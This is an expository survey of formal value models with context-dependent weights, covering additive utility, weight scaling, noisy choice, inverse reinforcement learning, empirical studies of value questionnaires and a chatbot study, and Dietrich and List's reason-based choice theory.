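# Formal models of human values with weights that depend on context

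## What a value model contains and how choices reveal it

A value model is a mathematical description of what a person cares about. It contains a list of values (such as fairness, safety or saving time), a rule for scoring how far each option realises each value, and a set of weights for how much each value counts when values conflict. Economists and psychologists worked out much of the underlying theory in the early 1960s, and decision analysts soon began using it to help people and organisations make choices that involve several goals. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the models because a machine that acts for someone needs some account of what that person wants.

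Some of these researchers let the weights depend on the situation. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a global pandemic. In this account, the person's values stay the same and only their relative weights change. Liscio and colleagues use "value inference" to mean working out which values people hold and how they rank them. How well this can be done by observing people's choices depends on the details of the model.

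### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of options, such as one route over another, and a value is a reason that can lie behind many rankings. Suppose two drivers both prefer the highway to the road through the city centre, one because it burns less fuel and the other because city traffic makes them nervous. Their preferences are identical, and a log of their trips would not show which driver had which reason. If both switch to electric cars that run on solar power, the first driver no longer has a reason to avoid the centre, but the second still does. No one could have predicted this from the ranking alone, because it covers only the options it ranks. The value behind it also applies to roads the driver has never seen and to other choices, such as how to heat a house.

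Much work on AI blurs the distinction between values and preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. A value model does name the values, but it still gives each option a single score. Ahmed and colleagues also object to this, arguing that treating alignment as maximising a score separates values from the circumstances in which people live by them. Weights that vary with context answer part of this objection, but probably not all of it.

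A value model needs a list of values. The best-known general list comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and power, on opposite sides. Some AI researchers use the list directly. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, represents a simulated person's state of mind as ten numbers, one for each Schwartz value, which the context raises or lowers. Liscio and colleagues consider such lists too generic for most practical uses and prefer values that people define for a particular setting. In route planning, for example, concern for the environment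 fits under Schwartz's universalism, but a short travel time has no obvious place in his list.

### The additive model

The simplest value model takes four steps to build. First, write down the values and number them 1 to m. Second, give each value a grounding map gᵢ, a function that takes an option e and returns a number gᵢ(e) saying how far that option realises the value. The grounding map is what gives a word like "sustainability" a definite meaning, for example litres of fuel burnt, with noise left out. Third, give each value a weight wᵢ(c), which may depend on the context c. The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1. Fourth, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

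U(c, e) = w₁(c)·g₁(e) + w₂(c)·g₂(e) + … + wₘ(c)·gₘ(e)

The model predicts that in context c the person picks the option with the highest U.

The additive form comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out for decision analysts in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In that tradition, "attributes" such as cost or size take the place of values, and the weights normally stay the same across situations. The models can get large. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) mention a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes and added up the results.

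Adding is legitimate only if the person's preferences satisfy a condition that Keeney and Raiffa call "mutual preferential independence". The way the person trades off any group of the values against each other must not depend on how well the option does on the rest. For example, if a driver who cares about time, fuel and comfort would accept ten extra minutes to save a litre of fuel on a smooth road, the driver must accept the same trade on a bumpy one. With three or more values, and setting aside some technical requirements, an additive model exists exactly when this condition holds. With only two values, there is no third value to vary, so the theory also needs the Thomsen condition. Roughly, this requires that if two trade-offs each leave the person indifferent, chaining them together does too.

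Preferences that break independence are easy to find. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Adding a score for the wine to a separate score for the main course cannot reproduce this pattern, because the better wine depends on the dish. Many decision analysts reply that such failures nearly always come from a badly chosen list of attributes. On this view, somebody who prefers pizza to steak but wants steak tomorrow after pizza today cares about variety, and the analyst should have included variety in the list. The reply is often right, but an analyst who can always add another attribute can make the additive model fit almost any preferences.

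### One traveller and two routes

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show most of what the model can do. A traveller can drive through the city centre or take the highway. Two values matter, efficiency and sustainability. The efficiency score is minus the travel time and the sustainability score is minus a fuel cost, so all scores are negative and scores closer to zero are better. The city route is a little faster, but the highway burns much less fuel.

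In their version, the traveller's weights stay the same from trip to trip. To make them depend on context, suppose the traveller gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 on business trips and 0.4 on leisure trips, with the remainder going to sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total on a business trip | Total on a leisure trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.84 | −1.92 |
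| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.92 | −1.56 |

The city route ranks higher on the business trip and the highway ranks higher on the leisure trip, even though the roads and the meanings of the two values are the same on both trips.

The city route scores 0.3 higher on efficiency and 0.8 lower on sustainability. If efficiency has weight w and sustainability has weight 1 − w, the city route is the better choice when 0.3w > 0.8(1 − w), or when w is above 8/11 (about 0.73).

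An observer who knows the scores and sees the business traveller take the city route therefore learns that w lies between 0.73 and 1. The choice doesn't narrow w any further, because weights of 0.75 and 0.99 predict it equally well. The leisure trip is even less informative, since every weight from 0 up to 0.73 fits. Further choices can narrow the range. If the business traveller later turns down a shortcut that scores 0.1 better on time but 0.6 worse on fuel, the weight must be below 6/7, about 0.86, so the range shrinks to between 0.73 and 0.86.

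Each choice adds one linear inequality of this kind. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that linear programming, a standard method, can check whether any weights satisfy all the inequalities and can then explore the full set of weights that do. If no weights fit, either the model is wrong or the person has answered inconsistently, and the analyst can ask the person to reconsider some judgements. The procedure needs more data when weights depend on context. A choice on a leisure trip does not constrain the weights on a business trip unless the analyst assumes some connection between the two, so ten choices spread over five contexts may leave every weight nearly as uncertain as before.

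### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

With a weight of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, the city route scores about −1.87 and the highway −1.80, so the traveller chooses the highway. Counting time in half-hours instead of hours would double both efficiency scores, to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the city route would then score about −3.07 and the highway −3.20, so the choice would flip even though the roads and the traveller hadn't changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this dependence on units. To get the original choice back, the analyst has to halve the weight on efficiency relative to the weight on sustainability.

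Only the product of weight and score affects the choice. This is why the highway wins in the original example, even though efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability and the city route is more efficient. The city route leads by only 0.3 on efficiency, while the highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability. Multiplying each gap by its weight gives 0.20 for efficiency and about 0.27 for sustainability, so sustainability has the larger effect on this particular choice.

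Decision analysts deal with the problem by fixing the scale first. In the normalised model that Smith and Dyer describe, the worst available level of each attribute scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then measures how much the person cares about the swing from worst to best on that attribute. On this scale, the weights in the route example change from 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability to about 0.43 and 0.57, so sustainability now has the larger weight.

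Asking people "how important is efficiency to you?" is therefore a poor way to find a weight. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that asking whether one attribute is more important than another makes no sense without reference to a scale. In theory, a person should give an attribute more weight when its range of outcomes is wider, because more is at stake. Fischer (1995) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Weights from questions about swings from worst to best, and from questions about trade-offs, grew with the range, but by less than the theory requires.

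The grounding maps have a similar weakness. The natural way to build them is to ask people to rate options on one value at a time, but Smith and Dyer show that this can fail. They imagine a person who values a life by multiplying a health score, the square root of the number of years, and a function of yearly spending. This person's preferences satisfy the independence condition, so an additive model exists, and it adds the logarithms of the three factors. If an analyst asks which level of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the natural answer is 0.6, but the correct level for the additive model is about 0.45. A sum built from the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order. Separate ratings are safe only if preferences also satisfy "difference independence", which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. This person's preferences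 violate that condition because better health is worth more to them in a longer life.

Comparing weights across contexts requires the same grounding maps, on the same scale, in both. Suppose a researcher finds that efficiency gets a higher weight on business trips than on leisure trips. If the business trips in the data were also longer, and the researcher rescaled the scores within each group, the difference in weights might reflect only a difference in the range of the original scores.

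### When choices are noisy

Real people do not always pick the option with the higher score. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For two options e and e′ in the same context,

P(person chooses e over e′) = exp U(c, e) / [exp U(c, e) + exp U(c, e′)]

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as e's score rises further above the other option's. The business traveller's totals differ by 0.08, so the formula predicts the city route on 52% of business trips. On leisure trips the difference is 0.36, and the formula predicts the highway 59% of the time. Multiplying every score by ten raises these figures to 69% and 97%. The overall size of the scores doesn't affect which option is best, but in this formula it determines how consistently the person chooses that option.

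A single choice gave only a range for the weight, but when choices are noisy, their long-run frequency can give a specific value. If the traveller takes the city route on 52% of business trips, the gap in scores must be 0.08, and only w = 0.8 produces that gap. This calculation works only if the observer already knows how noisy the traveller's choices are. A traveller with a weight of 0.9 whose choices are about 2.4 times less sensitive to differences in score would also take the city route 52% of the time. Choices between other pairs of routes can distinguish the two cases if the noise follows the assumed formula.

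An observer who overlooks the context can make a larger error. Suppose the traveller follows the weights strictly and makes equal numbers of business and leisure trips, but the observer never learns the purpose of any trip. The observer sees the traveller take the city route half the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits this record perfectly with a weight of 8/11 and a lot of noise, which describes neither kind of trip. The observer could then mistake a rule that depends on the trip's purpose for carelessness.

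The mathematics is consistent with both readings. With more than two options the formula becomes the "softmax" rule, which economists and machine-learning researchers justify differently. Economists assume that the person has private reasons that change from one occasion to the next and that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the person gets some benefit from varying their behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that under standard assumptions the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so they cannot be told apart by observing more choices. Separating a person's values from their errors requires assumptions from outside the data.

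Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to long sequences of them, so researchers can recover weights from whole journeys. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The method assumes that a person acts to collect as much reward as possible over time, and it works backwards from the behaviour to a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published real-world application used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. As Ng and Russell already recognised, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A trivial example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, which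 makes every route optimal. A subtler one gives the driver a bonus for reaching a certain junction and takes the same bonus back, adjusted for discounting, when the driver leaves it. The two cancel on every route, so behaviour doesn't change. Rawat and Rust stress that such rewards can lead to different predictions once the environment changes, for example when the city redirects a street so that the same turn leads somewhere else and the bonuses no longer cancel. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for agents who follow the softmax rule, observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to an added constant. Their proof requires the reward function to be the same in both environments, which isn't true if the new environment also changes the weights.

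### Is it irrational to let context matter?

A traveller can prefer the city route on Monday and the highway on Saturday without contradiction if the ranking covers pairs of context and option. The traveller ranks "city route on a business trip" above "highway on a business trip", and "highway on a leisure trip" above "city route on a leisure trip". These are four different items, so the two preferences don't conflict. Bouyssou and Pirlot cite a general theorem that a numerical function can represent any ranking of a finite set that compares every two items and contains no cycles. Applied to these pairs, the theorem means that U(c, e) is an ordinary utility function with one extra input. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A on the same trip would still be irrational in the usual sense. One can also criticise a person for letting a particular feature affect the choice, such as the order in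 which an app lists the routes, but that criticism is about which contexts should matter.

The theorem is permissive, and a model that allowed any function of context and option could fit any behaviour, so it would predict nothing. The additive form does rule out some behaviour. Suppose a third route scores −2.0 for efficiency and −1.9 for sustainability. It is more sustainable than the city route and faster than the highway, so neither of them beats it on both values. But for every w between 0 and 1, one of the other two routes has a higher total, so the third route never ranks first in any context. A traveller who regularly took it would show that the model is missing a value or has a wrong grounding map.

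Choices reveal much less about which part of the model depends on context. The ratio of the efficiency weight to the sustainability weight is 4 on business trips and 2/3 on leisure trips, so it is six times as high on business trips. A model with fixed weights of 0.4 for efficiency and 0.6 for sustainability ranks every pair of routes identically if each lost minute counts as six times as great a loss of efficiency on business trips. The models differ in whether the traveller cares more about efficiency on business trips or whether efficiency is measured differently there. To choose between them, a researcher has to ask the traveller or assume that one part of the model stays fixed.

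## Do people's value priorities change with the situation? Questionnaires compared with concrete cases

Weights that depend on context make a value model harder to fit, so they are worth the effort only if people weigh their values differently in different situations. Psychologists have measured values for decades, but mostly with questionnaires that leave the situation out. Two studies from 2026 found that people's questionnaire answers agree poorly with what they rank or choose in concrete cases. Changing weights are one of several possible explanations.

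### Stable values and activated values

Schwartz's theory, the source of the ten-value list, defines values as goals that hold across situations, so someone who cares about security cares about it at work, at home and among strangers. But Schwartz also writes that a value influences action only when the context makes it relevant. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) resolves this apparent conflict by separating "value traits" from "value states". A trait is how important a value is to a person in general, and a state is how important it is to them during one particular act. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is quicker to respond when a situation calls for kindness, but isn't kind on every occasion.

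To measure states, Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. This produced ratings for 9,416 acts.

The theory doesn't require treating a trait as a fixed set of weights and a state as weights that depend on context. Someone choosing between two equally safe jobs has no reason to think about security, however much it matters to them, because the security term is the same for both jobs and cancels out. If a value is "activated" whenever the options differ on it, fixed weights are enough to explain why different values guide different acts.

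### How the questionnaire produces one profile per person

The standard instrument is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), a set of short descriptions of people, called portraits. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, usually from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The versions in the studies below have 21, 40 or 57 portraits. The researcher averages the ratings for each value, then subtracts the respondent's overall average, because some people give high ratings to everything. For example, a respondent who averages 5 on benevolence, 3 on power and 4 overall gets scores of +1 and −1. Someone who rates every portrait half a point higher gets the same two scores. Each respondent ends up with a single profile, which is meant to describe them in every situation.

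These scores resemble the direct ratings of importance in Fischer's experiments. They are not weights in the additive model's sense, because the portraits contain no options to score. Researchers have to test whether the scores provide any information about trade-offs.

### What people rank first in concrete cases

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, ran such a test on a dataset they call Re3Culture. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, over 150 from each. Participants filled in the 21-item PVQ once. Then, over several rounds, they chose value-laden questions on topics such as family, work or law from a pool the researchers assembled from chatbot logs and other datasets. Participants could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for cultural importance, cultural distinctiveness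 and realism. For each question, they picked the relevant values from a list, ranked them by importance for the judgment and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected. The dataset covers more than 6,000 such questions.

The researchers asked participants for their rankings directly because people's answers often don't reveal them. Two participants both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but one (from Singapore) stressed accuracy and the other (from China) stressed public safety and social order. Preferences between chatbot replies are even less informative. Yao and colleagues examined an existing dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics and found that users gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a reply in only 11.4% of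 their comments, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%.

To compare the rankings with the questionnaire, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, assign every value label to one of Schwartz's ten values. They gave the top-ranked value a strength of 2 and the other selected values a strength of 1. For each pair of values with unequal strengths, they checked whether the participant's PVQ profile put the two in the same order. Suppose someone ranks conformity first and also selects self-direction and security. The researchers would check separately whether the profile places conformity above self-direction and whether it places conformity above security. They wouldn't compare self-direction with security, since both have a strength of 1.

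The profiles ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The small advantage is probably real, because profiles from people with less similar questionnaire answers did worse. The test is also strict because it only compares values that the participant had already picked as relevant, so a profile that correctly put power last gets no credit if the participant never selected power. But a value model has to predict how people order the relevant values, and the questionnaire barely helped with this.

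Some priorities reversed between topics. Yao and colleagues scaled the value strengths in each answer to add up to 1, then averaged them by topic. Conformity had a larger share than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a smaller share in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). Participants chose their own topics, so the averages come from partly different groups of people and don't show that any one person's priorities reversed.

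### Noise, mislabelling and coarse categories

One explanation for the 53% is that people have fixed weights but answer carelessly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of carelessness. In the study, 47 Americans completed the 40-item PVQ and responded to about 110 dilemmas taken from Reddit. For each dilemma, language models had written four possible actions, each meant to express a different Schwartz value. Five dilemmas appeared twice with the actions reordered, and participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. If everyone has a favourite action in each dilemma and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, the 69.4% implies that they choose their favourite about 83% of the time.

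That is a fair amount of noise, but much less than it would take to explain the questionnaire's 53% accuracy. If the questionnaire captured people's true order perfectly and slips in the rankings caused all the errors, 47% of the comparisons would be slips, and people answering the same question twice would contradict themselves about half the time. This calculation is crude because the two studies used different tasks, some participants may have remembered their first answer, and a questionnaire with about two portraits per value has errors of its own. But noise also doesn't explain why the rankings in Re3Culture were most alike when they came from the same culture and the same topic.

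Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.41 between participants' questionnaire scores and how often they chose the action for each value. Both measures were averaged across the group, so most individual mistakes should cancel out. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten values, and it partly depends on how appealing the language models made each value's action sound.

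Mislabelling could also have lowered the score in Re3Culture. GPT-5.4 received each value label without the question it came from, so it would put "respect" in the same category whether it concerned a parent or a court. Such errors push accuracy towards 50%, but they would have to be very common to account for the result. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and accuracy fell to 50% on every pair containing a wrong label, a questionnaire with a true accuracy of 80% would still score about 74%.

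Perhaps Schwartz's ten values are too few. Universalism, for example, covers both equality and the protection of nature, and a person can care about one without the other. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) offers some evidence from eight prolific commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. A language model, GPT-4o, had to predict whether a commenter would find the behaviour acceptable, using a few of that person's past comments as examples. With randomly chosen comments, the predictions reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 75.0. Choosing the comments by Schwartz's values raised this only to 75.8, while choosing them by 111 finer categories of value trade-off raised it to 78.1. Finer categories do seem to help, but two points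 among eight people is a small gain. Lee and Goldwasser reached 77.4 without any value categories, by choosing comments on similar situations and making sure that they included different verdicts.

### Fixed weights can produce changing priorities

The hardest explanation to rule out is that people's weights stay the same while the situations put different values at stake. Participants in Re3Culture ranked values by their importance for a particular judgment, which depends on how much the options differ on each value as well as on its weight. Suppose a person always weights self-direction at 0.6 and conformity at 0.4. In a question about changing careers, the options differ by 0.9 on self-direction and 0.2 on conformity. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.54 and 0.08, so self-direction matters more to the judgment. In a question about obeying an inconvenient law, the options differ by 0.2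 on self-direction and 0.8 on conformity, which gives 0.12 and 0.32. This person would rank self-direction first in the career question and conformity first in the legal one, the kind of reversal that Yao and colleagues found between topics.

The grounding map can change too, so that the same word refers to different things in different settings. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) came across this in *Value Faces*, a study of how people present themselves to different contacts. Eighteen participants, mostly young and university-educated, uploaded a total of 79 chat logs, each with one person or group. The researchers' software split the logs into conversations, and a language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each Schwartz value in each conversation. The researchers then averaged the ratings within each log, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations, to produce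 a value profile for each relationship.

The profiles did differ between relationships. Koo and colleagues set aside 30% of the conversations and matched each one to the relationship with the closest profile. They were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they showed more of a value towards one contact than another. When their answer wasn't neutral, it matched the direction the software had found 71.2% of the time. The researchers asked only about the largest differences, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower.

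But what people express in a chat is not the same as how they weigh values, and Koo and colleagues don't claim that it is. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where achievement was the topic. Another, who led one student project and was an ordinary member of a second, scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led. His weights may have changed with his role, but a leader also has different things to decide. A third participant compared her security scores in two work relationships and found that one reflected her cautious wording when she asked for permission, and the other her worries about data privacy. She remarked that "the same value could represent a different thing depending on the context." So the weight of security in one relationship can't be compared with its weight in the other.

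To distinguish changing weights from these alternatives, a researcher would have to offer the same person options with the same value scores in two different contexts. Neither Re3Culture nor Value Faces does this.

### A conversation that shifted people's answers

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer by keeping the dilemmas the same across groups. In their preregistered experiment, 200 American adults each gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, they completed a different third of the 57-item PVQ. The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Before writing their advice on it, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each) for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary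 of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

The main outcome, "personal focus", was the average score for values that concern one's own interests (such as achievement, power and self-direction) minus the average for values that concern other people and the social order (such as benevolence and tradition). Compared with the group that read the summary, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. Most of the change came from higher scores on achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the comparison group were close to zero.

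Random error would not shift three groups in the same direction, and differences in what was at stake can't explain the shift because each group saw the same mix of dilemmas. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that priorities themselves can change, at least as people report them. It also casts doubt on the questionnaire as a measure of stable traits, since the portraits describe what a person is like in general, yet answers changed within a session of about half an hour.

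The experiment doesn't show that the weights behind people's decisions changed. Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice favoured, so participants may have rated themselves as more ambitious and still given the same advice. The chatbot groups also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, so the extra thinking may have caused the shift, rather than anything the chatbots wrote.

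### When the same system measures and shifts values

In many proposals for value inference, a language model asks people about their values in conversation. Rahman and colleagues point out that a profile collected right after such a conversation may partly reflect priorities that the conversation brought to mind. In their experiment the shift had faded by the next task, but a stored profile would preserve it. If a system interviewed someone about a job offer, recorded a temporary rise in personal focus and used that profile for months, it would keep giving too much weight to career advancement. If the user followed its advice, the system could treat this as confirmation that the profile was right.

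Collecting more data might not fix the problem. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, so averaging over many users would not remove the error, and a second company's model might not reveal it. A value model with context-dependent weights could even fit the shift by treating "talking to the assistant" as another context in which the user cares more about achievement. It would then predict the user's answers well whether the shift was a real change in priorities or a distortion.

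User satisfaction also gives little warning of a shift. Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and their ratings of quality, trust and likeability did not significantly predict who shifted. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. Measuring again after a delay would have caught the shift in their own experiment, where it disappeared after one further task without AI.

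## Dietrich and List: separating what matters from how much it matters

A person whose priorities seem to change between situations may be weighing the same values differently, or may be taking different values into account. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a formal theory around the second possibility, in which a person ranks combinations of features in one fixed order and the context determines which features count. *Where do preferences come from?* (2012) uses the theory to explain how preferences form and change. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) extends it to choices, and *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) extends it to moral theories.

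Dietrich and List object that standard decision theory leaves out the reasons behind preferences. A teacher who explains why she didn't go into banking should mention what she saw in the two jobs, such as promoting learning or making money, and which of these she ranked higher.

### From properties to choices

The theory describes options by their properties, which are features that an option either has or lacks in a given context, such as being sweet. A property serves as both a value and its grounding map. For example, a person may care whether food is healthy, and the set of foods with that property determines what "healthy" means. When a value comes in amounts, the researcher can define one property for each amount, such as "total welfare is 15". A context includes the set of options on offer and can include other circumstances, such as background music or whether the person is drunk.

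The model of the person has two parts. The relevance function N gives, for each context c, the set N(c) of properties that matter there. The weighing relation ranks bundles (sets of properties) from better to worse, and it is the same in every context. To predict a choice, take each available option e, list all its properties in the context, P(e, c), and keep only the relevant ones:

bundle of e in c = P(e, c) ∩ N(c)

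The person chooses an option whose bundle ranks at least as high as the bundle of every other available option.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or unsweetened and healthy or unhealthy. Suppose the weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

When both properties matter, the unsweetened healthy cake has the bundle {healthy} and the sweet unhealthy one has the bundle {sweet}, so the person prefers the healthy cake. When only sweetness matters, the healthy cake's bundle is empty and the person prefers the sweet one. The preference reverses even though the weighing relation stays the same.

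If two contexts share all their "context properties" (features of the situation alone), then the same properties must be relevant in both. So a researcher who claims that the person cared about health on Monday but not on Saturday has to name a difference between the two days that could explain the shift.

### The guest who never takes the largest piece

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest whose choices look inconsistent but make good sense. A host offers a large, a medium and a small piece of cake. The guest wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest piece, so she takes the medium one. At another dinner the host offers only the medium and small pieces. The medium piece is now the largest, so she takes the small one.

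She chose the medium piece over the small one at the first dinner, and the small piece over the medium one at the second. No ranking of the three pieces is consistent with both choices. Dietrich and List (2014) note in *Reason-Based Rationalization* that behaviour like hers violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency in economics, and so counts as irrational.

The inconsistency disappears when the ranking covers bundles. Let the relevant properties be the three sizes and "polite", which a piece has when it isn't the largest on offer. Dietrich and List give a ranking for a polite guest who chooses fruit. Adapted to cake, it is

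{medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {large} > {medium} > {small}

| On offer | Large piece | Medium piece | Small piece | Guest takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | {large} | {medium, polite} | {small, polite} | Medium |
| Medium and small | – | {medium} | {small, polite} | Small |

The medium piece of cake is the same at both dinners, but taking it is polite only at the first. One ranking of bundles accounts for both choices.

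A defender of the standard theory could treat "medium piece with a larger one on offer" and "medium piece with no larger one on offer" as two different options. Dietrich and List reply that if the description of an option includes the whole context, each option is available only once. Any set of choices will then fit some ranking, which will just list what the person did.

### Two ways for context to matter

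The same properties are relevant to the guest at both dinners. Context matters to her because one of those properties, politeness, depends on the other pieces. Dietrich and List call this "context-relatedness". They distinguish it from "context-variance", where the context changes which properties are relevant. A person's choices can involve either, both or neither. Dietrich and List show this with four people choosing from a fruit basket, where a fruit is "polite" if it isn't the last of its kind.

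| Person | Relevant properties | Context changes what is relevant? | Relevant properties refer to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | No | No |
| Pauline | Size and politeness | No | Yes |
| Coco | Size if the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, otherwise nothing | Yes | No |
| William | Size and politeness, but only size if the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit | Yes | Yes |

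William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often lies behind framing effects, as when people reverse their choice between two health programmes because the description mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. They associate context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms. They don't offer this contrast as a strict rule, and it would be a bad one, because caring about different things at work and at home can be sensible.

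In a value model, context-variance means that the weights depend on the context, and context-relatedness means that the grounding maps do. The relevance function is a restricted kind of context-dependent weight, because it can switch a property on or off but can't make it count slightly more.

Choices don't always reveal which kind of context-dependence produced them. The cake guest's choices at both dinners also fit a rival account in which politeness plays no part. When a large piece is on offer, she cares only whether a piece is medium, and otherwise she cares only whether it is small. The two accounts predict different choices if the host offers just a large and a small piece. The polite guest takes the small one, whereas the guest in the rival account is indifferent because neither piece is medium.

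Further observations won't always show whether context changes what matters or how much it matters. Dietrich and List prove that if choices have any explanation of this kind, they also have one in which the same properties are relevant everywhere. That explanation treats every property on the researcher's list as relevant in every context and accounts for the choices by how the person ranks these larger bundles of properties. Politeness is then always relevant to William, but he ranks "big fruit, with chocolate in the basket" above "small polite fruit, with chocolate in the basket". Context-relatedness is harder to remove, because without politeness, only contrived rules like the rival account can explain the cake guest's choices.

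### Which choices fit the theory

Dietrich and List prove that, for a fixed list of properties, a person's choices have an explanation of this kind exactly when they meet two conditions. First, if two options have the same listed properties in a context, the person is willing to choose both or neither. Second, the person is willing to choose an available bundle if, for every other available bundle, there is some context in which they chose the first bundle while the other was also available.

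The cake guest shows how the consistency condition works. If the list contains only sizes, she fails it. She chose {medium} at the first dinner when {small} was available, so she should be willing to choose {medium} at the second, but she isn't. She passes if the list also contains politeness, because she then chose {medium, polite} at the first dinner, and that bundle isn't available at the second.

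The same mathematics applies to moral theories, with "permissible" in place of "chosen". Dietrich and List combine the two conditions into one and show that a theory's verdicts can be represented in this way exactly when the verdicts satisfy the combined condition.

In their earlier paper, Dietrich and List start from a person's preferences in different states of mind and ask when a single weighing relation could explain all of them. The main condition is that making a new property relevant must not change the preference between two options that both lack it. If sweetness starts to matter, the ranking of two unsweetened cakes must stay the same, because each cake still has the same relevant properties. If the ranking flipped, the person would have changed how they weigh properties, which the theory rules out. The proof also assumes that if two sets of properties could each be the relevant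 set, their overlap could be too.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

A moral theory's verdicts don't determine its reasons. Take a theory on which parents should promote every child's welfare but give their own child's welfare double weight. Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. One option gives Alfie 3 units of welfare and Bertie 0, and the other gives Alfie 1 and Bertie 3. Alf should pick the first, which scores 2·3 + 0 = 6 against 2·1 + 3 = 5. Bert should pick the second, which scores 1 + 2·3 = 7 against 3 + 2·0 = 3. Dietrich and List represent this theory in three ways:

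- **Changing weights.** The relevant properties are Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, and the weighing relation depends on which father is choosing. This requires an extension of the basic theory, which has only one weighing relation.
- **The chooser's identity in the bundle.** Every bundle also contains "the agent is Alf" or "the agent is Bert". A single weighing relation ranks the bundles that mention Alf by one formula and the bundles that mention Bert by another.
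- **"My child" as a property.** The relevant properties are the welfare of the agent's own child and the welfare of the other child, with fixed weights of 2 and 1.

All three versions lead to the same verdict in every choice either father could face, but they explain it differently and don't extend equally well to new cases. If a third parent joined the group, the version with "my child" would already cover her, whereas the other two would need a new formula.

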